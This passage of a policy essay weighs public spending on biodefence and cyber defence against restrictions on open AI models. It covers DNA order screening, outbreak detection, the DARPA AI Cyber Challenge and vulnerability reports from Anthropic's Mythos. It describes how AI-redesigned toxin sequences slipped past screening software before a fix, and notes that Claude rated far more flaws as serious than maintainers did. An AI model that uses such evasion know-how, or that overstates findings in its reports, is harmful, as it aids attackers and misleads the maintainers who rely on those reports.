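The European Union has the most explicit legal rules for open models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, began to apply to general-purpose models a year later. Developers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free licence are exempt from some requirements, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

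The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models, open or not, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. DeepSeek-R1 falls below the threshold but exceeds the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

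Lawmakers thus made lighter treatment depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how well defended Europe is. The threshold would stay the same even if every European hospital doubled its security budget. The Act has no equivalent to Tse and colleagues' proposal to tie release to societal resilience.

The European Union funds both open models and defence, partly through the same programme. Digital Europe, a fund for digital technology, is contributing about €20.6 million to OpenEuroLLM, a project that began building open language models in February 2025. It also pays for cyber defence. In August 2025 the Commission gave ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private companies that governments can call on after a major attack. A separate law, the Cyber Solidarity Act, created the reserve, which would be just as useful against an attack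 that involved no AI.

Health preparedness has an even looser connection to open models. The EU set up HERA, its health emergency authority, in 2021 because of Covid, and planned to spend €6 billion through it between 2022 and 2027. That budget predates ChatGPT, so it can't have been offered in exchange for an agreement on open models. HERA could still be useful in a future agreement, because officials who want better biodefence could expand an existing buyer of vaccines and medicines instead of founding a new one.

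Germany resisted strict rules on AI models during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, joining France and Italy in November 2023 in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding requirements. Its most relevant programme, though, concerns ordinary open-source software.

A handful of volunteers maintained Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. In December 2021 a flaw in it exposed an enormous number of computer systems. In October 2022 the German government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, to pay for the upkeep of free software that companies and governments rely on. By the end of 2024 the fund had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects, including Log4j. One contract, for €686,400, paid for security and maintenance work on the operating system FreeBSD.

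The fund's work is both defensive and open because it repairs code that anyone can use. An improvement made for a German ministry also reaches a Brazilian hospital that installs the update. Funding repairs doesn't require anyone to decide whether an open model would help attackers more than defenders. It also partly addresses the complaint from maintainers who couldn't keep up with the flaws Mythos found, since a paid maintainer has more time for patching than a volunteer.

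But the German fund is a precedent for public funding, not for a settlement over AI. It started before ChatGPT, aims to make digital infrastructure secure and independent, and places no conditions on releasing model weights. A supporter of AI restrictions could back a tenfold increase in its budget and still want mandatory tests for new open models.

In the table, "on paper" means that officials put a connection between openness and defence in writing but attached no money or binding trigger to it.

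| Commitment | Connection between defence and openness | Budget | Delivery by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NTIA's advice on open models, 2024 | Consider defences before or instead of restrictions; on paper | None | Trump revoked the underlying order; some model testing went ahead |
| US: Action Plan, open models | Defence not among the reasons given | $75 million for Ai2, committed after the plan | Commitment made in August 2025 |
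| US: Action Plan, biosecurity | Separate item in the same plan; on paper | Not enough for NIST to enforce screening | Policy issued 15 months late, phasing in until October 2027 |
| US: Action Plan, infrastructure | Separate item in the same plan; on paper | None in the plan | Group for sharing vulnerabilities announced in July 2026 |
| US: Action Plan, synthetic media | Separate item in the same plan; on paper | None in the plan | Asked for guidance and comments, with no defence to deploy |
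| UK: systemic safety grants and Challenge Fund | Separate; meant to build trust in AI generally | Up to £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase, then £5 million | Both schemes opened to researchers |
| EU: AI Act, cyber reserve and HERA | Separate laws; release rules depend on the model | €36 million for the reserve; €6 billion planned for HERA | Model rules in effect from August 2025; ENISA given the reserve that month |
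| Germany: Sovereign Tech Fund | Repairing open software is the defence, but AI models are not covered | More than €20 million by the end of 2024 | Paid for work on about 60 projects |

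## What can public money buy in biodefence?

Public money can pay for defences at several points between an attacker's plan and a pandemic. DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. If a pathogen gets out, laboratories can detect it early, masks and clean air can slow its spread, and vaccines and drugs can protect people. Most government rules cover the first of these defences, screening DNA orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science*, in an interview relayed by 王, that such screening is necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

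### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA online by uploading a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. A careful supplier first runs software that compares the sequence with known dangerous ones, such as smallpox genes. If there is a match, an employee finds out who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains that this is a good place to intervene because an order reveals both what someone wants to make and who they are.

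Software for screening DNA orders need not cost much. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that keeps customers' sequences private. Staff cost more, because they have to verify customers and review false alarms. Real alarms are very rare. Twist Bioscience, a major supplier, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). If a supplier checked a million sequences a year and its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would review 1,000 innocent sequences a year and usually find no criminal.

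IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on improving the system. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, doubling their number would cost less than $12.5 million a year. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They want more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or these machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

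*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the largest suppliers generally do screen. Many of the rest operate in countries whose governments have never considered screening, so an offer of free software and training might persuade these suppliers to start.

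### Could AI-redesigned proteins get past the software?

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble those of known threats. Biologists use AI to redesign proteins for medicines and industry, and a toxin redesigned this way might keep its harmful shape but have a sequence too different from the original for the software to detect.

A Microsoft-led team tested whether four screening programs could catch toxins redesigned with AI. Citing a press report, Schneier (2025) writes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that the researchers started with 72 toxins and used open-source AI tools to generate about 75,000 variants. Two of the programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through. The news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that one program missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

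The team kept the weakness secret while it spent ten months working with the software's developers on a fix, which went to suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. After the fix, the programs detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 25%, which describes only the worst program, because it is an average over four programs for a selected group of variants.

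The test was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful if made. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins was reassuring, because it suggested that the design tools it tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated software while keeping it working. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues then gave the four programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two passed without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

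They don't expect this to last. If design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, programs that rely on resemblance will fail. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a sequence does, and none is ready for them to use. Schneier expects the designers of dangerous proteins to outpace the detectors. He may eventually be right, but the evidence up to mid-2026 favours the detectors, as long as someone keeps paying for updates.

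### What the law requires

No US statute requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. The national policy of November 2026 covers only federally funded buyers, who will have to use certified suppliers. As NTI explains, these suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

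*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither is law. Benchtop machines that laboratories already own are another gap. As Gronvall pointed out, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, so a government could usefully pay for the exchange.

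Screening is voluntary in the United Kingdom. The government published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but Hopkins notes that it lacks an enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition.

The broadest proposal is the European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. The law is not yet in force, and Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027.

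US market rules for synthetic DNA could also influence foreign suppliers, who will not want to lose American customers. Those customers buy about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Hopkins thinks the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

### Noticing an outbreak

Screening does not protect against natural viruses or viruses stolen from a laboratory. Doctors notice some outbreaks when patients arrive with strange symptoms, but people may have been spreading the disease for weeks by then.

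Infected people shed viruses into sewage, so one sample can cover a whole city. A laboratory can run a cheap test for a specific virus. To find an unknown one, it has to sequence all the genetic material in the sample, most of which comes from harmless microbes, and search for anything suspicious or fast-growing. Swabs from patients or air travellers contain much more of a respiratory virus, but each swab covers only one person.

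In 2022, routine sewage testing in London found related polioviruses over several months. Officials offered children a booster vaccine, and nobody in London is known to have been paralysed. In New York State that year, officials learned of the virus only when a young man became paralysed, and then found it in sewage collected weeks earlier. Laboratories already knew how to find poliovirus. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats Covid as a stress test that biological monitoring systems failed.

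A simple model shows what a better system would be worth. Suppose infections double every D days, and that a sample can reveal the virus once N₀ people have caught it. Laboratories take a sample every s days and need L days to analyse it. In the worst case, the outbreak becomes detectable just after a sample, and by the time anyone notices, the number infected is

N = N₀ × 2^((s + L)/D)

With invented but reasonable values of four days for both D and L, the worst cases are:

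| | Weekly samples | Daily samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable at 1,000 infections | About 6,700 | About 2,400 |
| Detectable at 100 infections | About 670 | About 240 |

Sampling daily instead of weekly cuts the number by a factor of 2.8, while a tenfold improvement in sensitivity cuts it by a factor of ten. At an assumed $2,000 per sample, a network of 50 sites would cost $5.2 million a year with weekly samples and $36.5 million with daily ones. The tenfold improvement in sensitivity might require sequencing about ten times as much material from each sample, because a virus carried by a tenth as many people makes up a tenth as much of the sewage. If sequencing makes up most of the bill, improving sensitivity looks like slightly better value.

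Frequent sampling also limits the harm from a missed detection. If a laboratory misses the virus in a weekly sample, infections more than triple before the next one. With daily sampling, they grow by 19% between samples.

A city that already tests its sewage for pathogens can add sampling sites within months. Building a national network and agreeing on who may declare an emergency because of an unusual genetic sequence will probably take years. Early warning also saves lives only if officials can act on it.

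### Masks and respirators

A respirator is a tightly fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. The common American type, the N95, stops at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, although air leaking around the edges reduces the protection. The filter works equally well whether the particles carry influenza or a virus nobody has seen before.

Respirators need to be stockpiled before an outbreak. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The government had distributed tens of millions during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters might be a better buy, since one can last a worker through a whole pandemic. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion,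 plus storage and spare filters.

Persuading people to wear masks is harder than supplying them. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2021), Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues gave free masks to people in randomly chosen Bangladeshi villages and encouraged their use. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from about 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, and most people still didn't wear them properly. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a good respirator would protect a nurse who wore it all day, but a better guide to what would happen if a government posted masks to everyone without ensuring that people wore them.

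### Cleaner indoor air

Clean air protects people even if they do nothing to protect themselves. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and filters remove particles from it. If infected people add virus at a steady rate, its concentration is inversely proportional to the rate at which either method supplies clean air. Raising that rate from two room volumes an hour to six cuts the concentration to a third.

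Portable air filters are the quickest option, because a school can plug them in on the day they arrive, while rebuilding ventilation systems takes years. Two $300 machines in each of 100,000 classrooms would cost $60 million, before electricity and replacement filters.

Far-ultraviolet lamps could disinfect indoor air much more effectively than ventilation alone. Their light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so people can stay in the room. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps reduced the airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to another 184 air changes an hour. The light also produces some ozone, an irritant that ventilation has to remove.

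It is much easier to show that ultraviolet light kills bacteria in a chamber than to show that it prevents disease. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils in Philadelphia classrooms with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp caught the disease, compared with about 54% in classrooms without the lamps. Later trials were less successful, probably in part because children also infected each other on buses and at home.

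The same problem limits any programme confined to public buildings. Suppose each infected person would infect three others and, as Buterin estimated, clean air cuts transmission fourfold. If every room had clean air, that number would fall from three to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. If only half of the infections would otherwise have happened in rooms with clean air, it would fall to 3 × (0.5 + 0.5/4), or about 1.9, and the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

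### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines are the strongest defence but usually arrive last. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised its first Covid vaccine in December. Scientists had designed the vaccines within weeks, so most of the year went on trials and manufacturing, which may be harder than design to speed up with AI.

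Distribution took even longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Even so, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year. The US government paid $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine, or $19.50 each, which looks like a bargain in hindsight.

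CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a threat. Governments can help by paying for trials on representative viruses from each family and by keeping factories ready between pandemics. But success with coronaviruses doesn't guarantee success with other viruses, and scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, which they identified in 1983.

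A drug can be quicker if it already exists. A stockpiled antiviral that works against several related viruses could reach patients in the first weeks of a pandemic, whereas Pfizer's Covid pill, Paxlovid, reached Americans two years into the last one. In its main trial, Paxlovid reduced hospital admissions and deaths among high-risk unvaccinated patients by almost 90%, but patients had to start taking it within days of falling ill.

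### Does biology favour attackers?

Amodei's view that biology favours attackers is mostly right for vaccines. If infections double every four days, they double 25 times in 100 days, a 33-million-fold increase. A vaccine that met CEPI's 100-day target would still arrive after the virus had run out of people to infect.

Passive defences change this calculation because people can install them years in advance, without knowing what the pathogen will be. Suppose officials notice the outbreak at 240 infections, as in the best case above, and respirators and clean air stretch the doubling time from 4 days to 20. Infections then double five times in 100 days, reaching about 7,700, which leaves many people for the vaccine to protect. Neither defence would have been enough if the government had funded it alone, since the vaccine would have arrived too late and air filters might only have slowed the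 outbreak.

Carrying out a biological attack is also harder than it sounds. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money, scientists and years to work, but its attempts to use anthrax failed. James Diggans of Twist told Michigan Public that the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". But AI could supply some of the skill that earlier groups lacked, and having few attackers doesn't help much if one of them can start a pandemic.

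Passive defences have gaps too. Clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch, food or mosquitoes. The toxins in the Microsoft-led study don't spread from person to person, so screening and treatment are the useful defences against them.

A biological attacker therefore has the advantage over an unprepared society, and most societies are unprepared. Preparation could remove much of that advantage, at least for airborne diseases, though nobody has tried these measures together on a national scale against a fast-moving epidemic. Amodei's case for testing models before release is strongest now, while the respirators and filters are not in place.

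### What both camps can accept

Public money can buy air filters, respirators, sewage monitoring and vaccine factories, none of which place a duty on anyone who publishes an AI model. They would be worth having even if AI never helped a terrorist, so supporters of open models can vote for them without conceding that open models are dangerous. Supporters of AI restrictions can also vote for them without giving up any proposed limit.

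DNA synthesis screening has the best evidence of support from both sides. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for a law to make screening mandatory. Anthropic and three backers of the July letter on open weights therefore agreed on this measure, though somebody would still have to pay to enforce the law.

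The two sides will find it harder to agree on customer checks. A supplier that verifies identities, keeps records for eight years and reports flagged orders controls who can buy, and may favour a university over an amateur or a start-up. Hopkins warns that larger suppliers stand to gain from the rules because they can more easily absorb the cost of compliance. Open-source advocates say the same about AI regulation. Public funding for free screening tools and public standards can reduce the problem, because small firms then don't have to build their own systems.

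Some of the defence also depends on secrecy. The Microsoft-led researchers restricted access to their data and software, and a non-profit decides who has a legitimate need for them. Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. People who believe openness makes software safer may find this uncomfortable, although one of the main screening programs is open source.

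The sharpest disagreement is over biological data and AI design tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make recommendations on governing both, and on DNA screening. A White House policy on high-risk biological research also calls for officials to watch for dangers from AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In Europe, the draft Biotech Act would create an advisory group to monitor risks, including those from biological AI models (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). Monitoring doesn't itself restrict anyone, but it could lead to limits on who may download a design tool or the data needed to train one.

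Both camps can cite the Microsoft-led study. Supporters of restrictions can point out that the researchers made their suspicious variants with open-source tools. Open-source advocates can reply that the researchers then repaired the screening software while the tools remained available to everyone, including people designing snakebite antidotes. That reply holds only as long as the repaired software works. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that advances in protein design will gradually undermine screening, and Monrad and colleagues say they may one day have to give screening a lower priority. If screening is undermined before anyone has built software that predicts what a sequence does, open-source advocates will lose their best alternative to limits on the design tools.

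## What can public money buy in cyber defence?

A repair to a computer program costs almost nothing to copy, so every computer that runs the program could in principle have it within a day. But many hospitals and water companies take months to install repairs, and some never do. AI has made flaws much easier to find and somewhat easier to repair, but it has hardly changed how long installation takes. Public money will therefore probably do the most good in getting repairs installed, which AI companies have the least reason to pay for.

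### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free program that encrypts their connections. In 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found a way to forge the certificates that wolfSSL uses to recognise a genuine website. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

Getting rid of a flaw like this takes six steps:

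1. Somebody finds a possible flaw.
2. An expert checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers, usually allowing them 90 days before publishing the details.
4. The maintainers write a patch and test it.
5. They release the patch.
6. Everyone who runs the program installs it.

The wolfSSL maintainers have released their patch. But wolfSSL is built into other products, so a router manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software, and then each owner has to update the router.

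Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the numbers of reports and repairs in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

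Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some repairs and some reports are mistaken. But nobody had yet checked or reported another 28,000 or so possible flaws. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and warns that many users may not install a patch after its release.

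### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US government has tested whether AI can find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart in health. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final in August 2025.

According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the final planted flaws in real open-source programs, many of them important to infrastructure or healthcare. They based the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that an AI model couldn't have memorised the answers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits, and its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help.

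A patch submitted promptly earned six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned at most two. Both lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. A team also lost about 6% of its score for a task if only half of its submissions on that task were right. These rules rewarded repair much more than discovery, which is a sensible use of public prize money when discovery is already getting cheap.

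In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs. They supplied none for the real flaws they found in C programs.

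DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a copy of DARPA's slides, defines a task as any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a judgment on somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. As the price of a repair, $152 is far too low, but $8,300 is too high because seven teams were repeating each other's work.

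The patches were also less reliable than they looked. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler AI agents, using a model from early 2025, and had people examine every patch that passed the automatic tests. Between 38% and 46% were wrong. One stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at edges. Generating the patches cost $341 in AI fees, while checking them took two person-weeks, or about $7,700 of an engineer's time at an assumed salary of $200,000. Newer models should do better, but somebody still has to decide whether a patch is safe to release.

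Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running after others had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques, but using them reliably, would have finished in the top three. A government that wants a tool for a power company should therefore pay for the engineering that makes it reliable as well as for research into new techniques.

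The competition offered $29.5 million in prizes, including $4 million for the winner. Finalists had to agree to release their systems as open source. DARPA and ARPA-H then set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

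Infrastructure operators have been slower to take up the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. The best result so far comes from Trail of Bits, the runner-up, which is working with the US health department on medical devices. Their project has fixed many flaws, with help from hospitals and their suppliers.

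### What Glasswing found and what its partners repaired

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations that maintain important software use its Mythos model before attackers had anything similar. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The project began with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more in June.

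The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic based this figure on a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It has not published how many of the flaws have been repaired.

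| Programme | Flaws found | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 43 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches supplied |
| Challenge teams' later work, to March 2026 | 83 | No separate count |
| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 | No total published |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning, to November 2026 | 37,966 possible; 6,009 confirmed by outside firms | 629 |
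| Mozilla's tests of Mythos on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Google's CodeMender, first six months, to October 2025 | No count | 72 |

Mozilla did so well because it has paid staff who know the code and can send an update to every user. In an earlier trial, Anthropic found that Mozilla was happy to receive unchecked reports in bulk. Companies that scanned their own code with another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

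Other maintainers have found the reports less useful. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and not yet decided on the other nine. If a model exaggerates how serious flaws are, volunteers also spend time on the wrong ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

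The count of repairs is disputed too. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain, and doubted that Mythos was better than other models at this work. Even on the higher count, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. A public programme should publish its repairs as well as its discoveries, because discoveries alone can make it look successful while users remain exposed.

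### Removing whole classes of flaw

Repairing flaws one at a time leaves the cause in place. Many come from the programming language C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. If a program reserves 32 bytes for a name and receives 40, the extra eight can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can choose those bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. About two-thirds of the numbered flaws that Anthropic listed publicly in early November were memory errors of this general kind.

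Rust, a newer language than C, prevents most memory errors. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects many unsafe operations, and a running program stops if it tries to write outside its memory. Since 2024, DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) has funded research on using AI and other software to translate C code into Rust automatically.

Translating C into Rust is difficult because C code often doesn't record which part of a program is responsible for a piece of memory. A crude translator can get around this by marking the result "unsafe", but that switches off some of Rust's protections and defeats the purpose. TRACTOR aims for code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Somebody must also confirm that the new program does everything the old one did, including odd behaviour that other software relies on.

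Translating all old code into safer languages may not be necessary. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. New code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws. Public money for translation is therefore best spent on old programs that are exposed to attackers and that nobody plans to replace.

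Rust would not have prevented the forged certificates, because wolfSSL's mistake was in how it checked them. Formal verification can rule out mistakes like this. Programmers write down exactly what the program must do, such as never accepting an invalid certificate, and then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries.

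Researchers in Australia announced in 2009 that they had verified seL4, the core of an operating system. DARPA later funded its use in an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls.

The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including the development of tools. At that rate, verifying Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines used in the AI Cyber Challenge, would take over 11,000 person-years. AI should greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and a small checking program can confirm each one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But people still have to specify the right property, because proving the wrong one doesn't make the software secure.

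### Paying the people who maintain shared software

In 2024 an attacker nearly placed a back door in many Linux systems through XZ, a free compression program. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of the program's overworked volunteer maintainer. A Microsoft engineer found the back door after noticing that logins had become half a second slower. Paying a second maintainer would have made the attack harder without requiring an AI model.

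Clearing the current backlog of 4,458 unrepaired flaws would not be expensive by government standards. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If every flaw in the backlog took two full weeks of work by an engineer earning $200,000 a year, the salaries would come to about $34 million. That is probably too high, because many of the flaws are minor and maintainers don't spend the full two weeks working on one patch. Finding people who know the code is harder than funding them, so a permanent salary for an existing maintainer is likely to achieve more than a short contract for a newcomer.

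In August, Anthropic promised almost exactly that amount, $35 million, for open-source security, but in the form of credits. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that "credits are not maintainers", since they help only projects that already have people to use them. European rules that took effect on 11 September require organisations that support open-source projects to keep a security policy and report flaws that attackers are using. These requirements are reasonable, but they add work for groups that may have few paid staff.

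Companies on both sides of the argument over open models run those models on Linux and other free software, so both camps have a reason to support public funding for maintainers' salaries, of the kind Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund provides.

### When everyone knows the remedy

Sometimes the fix for a security flaw has existed for years. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public key that includes the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who works out the two primes can read messages encrypted with that key or forge its owner's signature.

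The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

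The work needed by the best known method grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number is more than 30 billion times as hard. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys. This method is still far from being able to break 2048-bit keys.

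Companies that issue website certificates stopped using 1024-bit keys more than ten years ago, and in 2024 NIST published new encryption standards designed to resist future quantum computers. But some email systems and older equipment still use 1024-bit keys, and a few devices have the key fixed in their hardware. Owners have to find every old key, change those that software can change and replace the remaining devices. More research on encryption would not protect a pumping station that still uses the old kind, but public money could pay for the search and for new equipment in places that can't afford it.

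### Do defenders have the advantage?

Open-source advocates expect capable AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have the source code and can act first. This is convincing for a company like Mozilla, whose engineers can scan new code before releasing it and most of whose users receive updates automatically.

Defenders have less of an advantage in an open-source project with one volunteer, since attackers can read the same code. A patch can even help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A hospital usually has neither the source code of its scanners nor permission to alter them.

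Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published patch into a working attack, and a hospital needs 60 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital still takes 60, it is exposed for 59 days. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI could nearly double the time a slow defender is exposed without creating any new flaws.

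The evidence from real attacks is mixed. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers using any of the 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or those flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, so the low count is weak evidence for either side. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so AI is speeding up more of an attacker's work than the search for flaws.

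AI therefore favours defenders who control their own code and updates, and probably favours attackers against organisations that don't. This affects how long Toner's adaptation buffer needs to be. A few months in which only defenders have a new model may be enough for Firefox, but not for a hospital that may keep an unpatchable scanner for ten years.

### Reaching hospitals, schools and utilities

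In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many hospital trusts in England hadn't installed it two months later, when a malicious program called WannaCry spread through the flaw. The attack disrupted about a third of the country's trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

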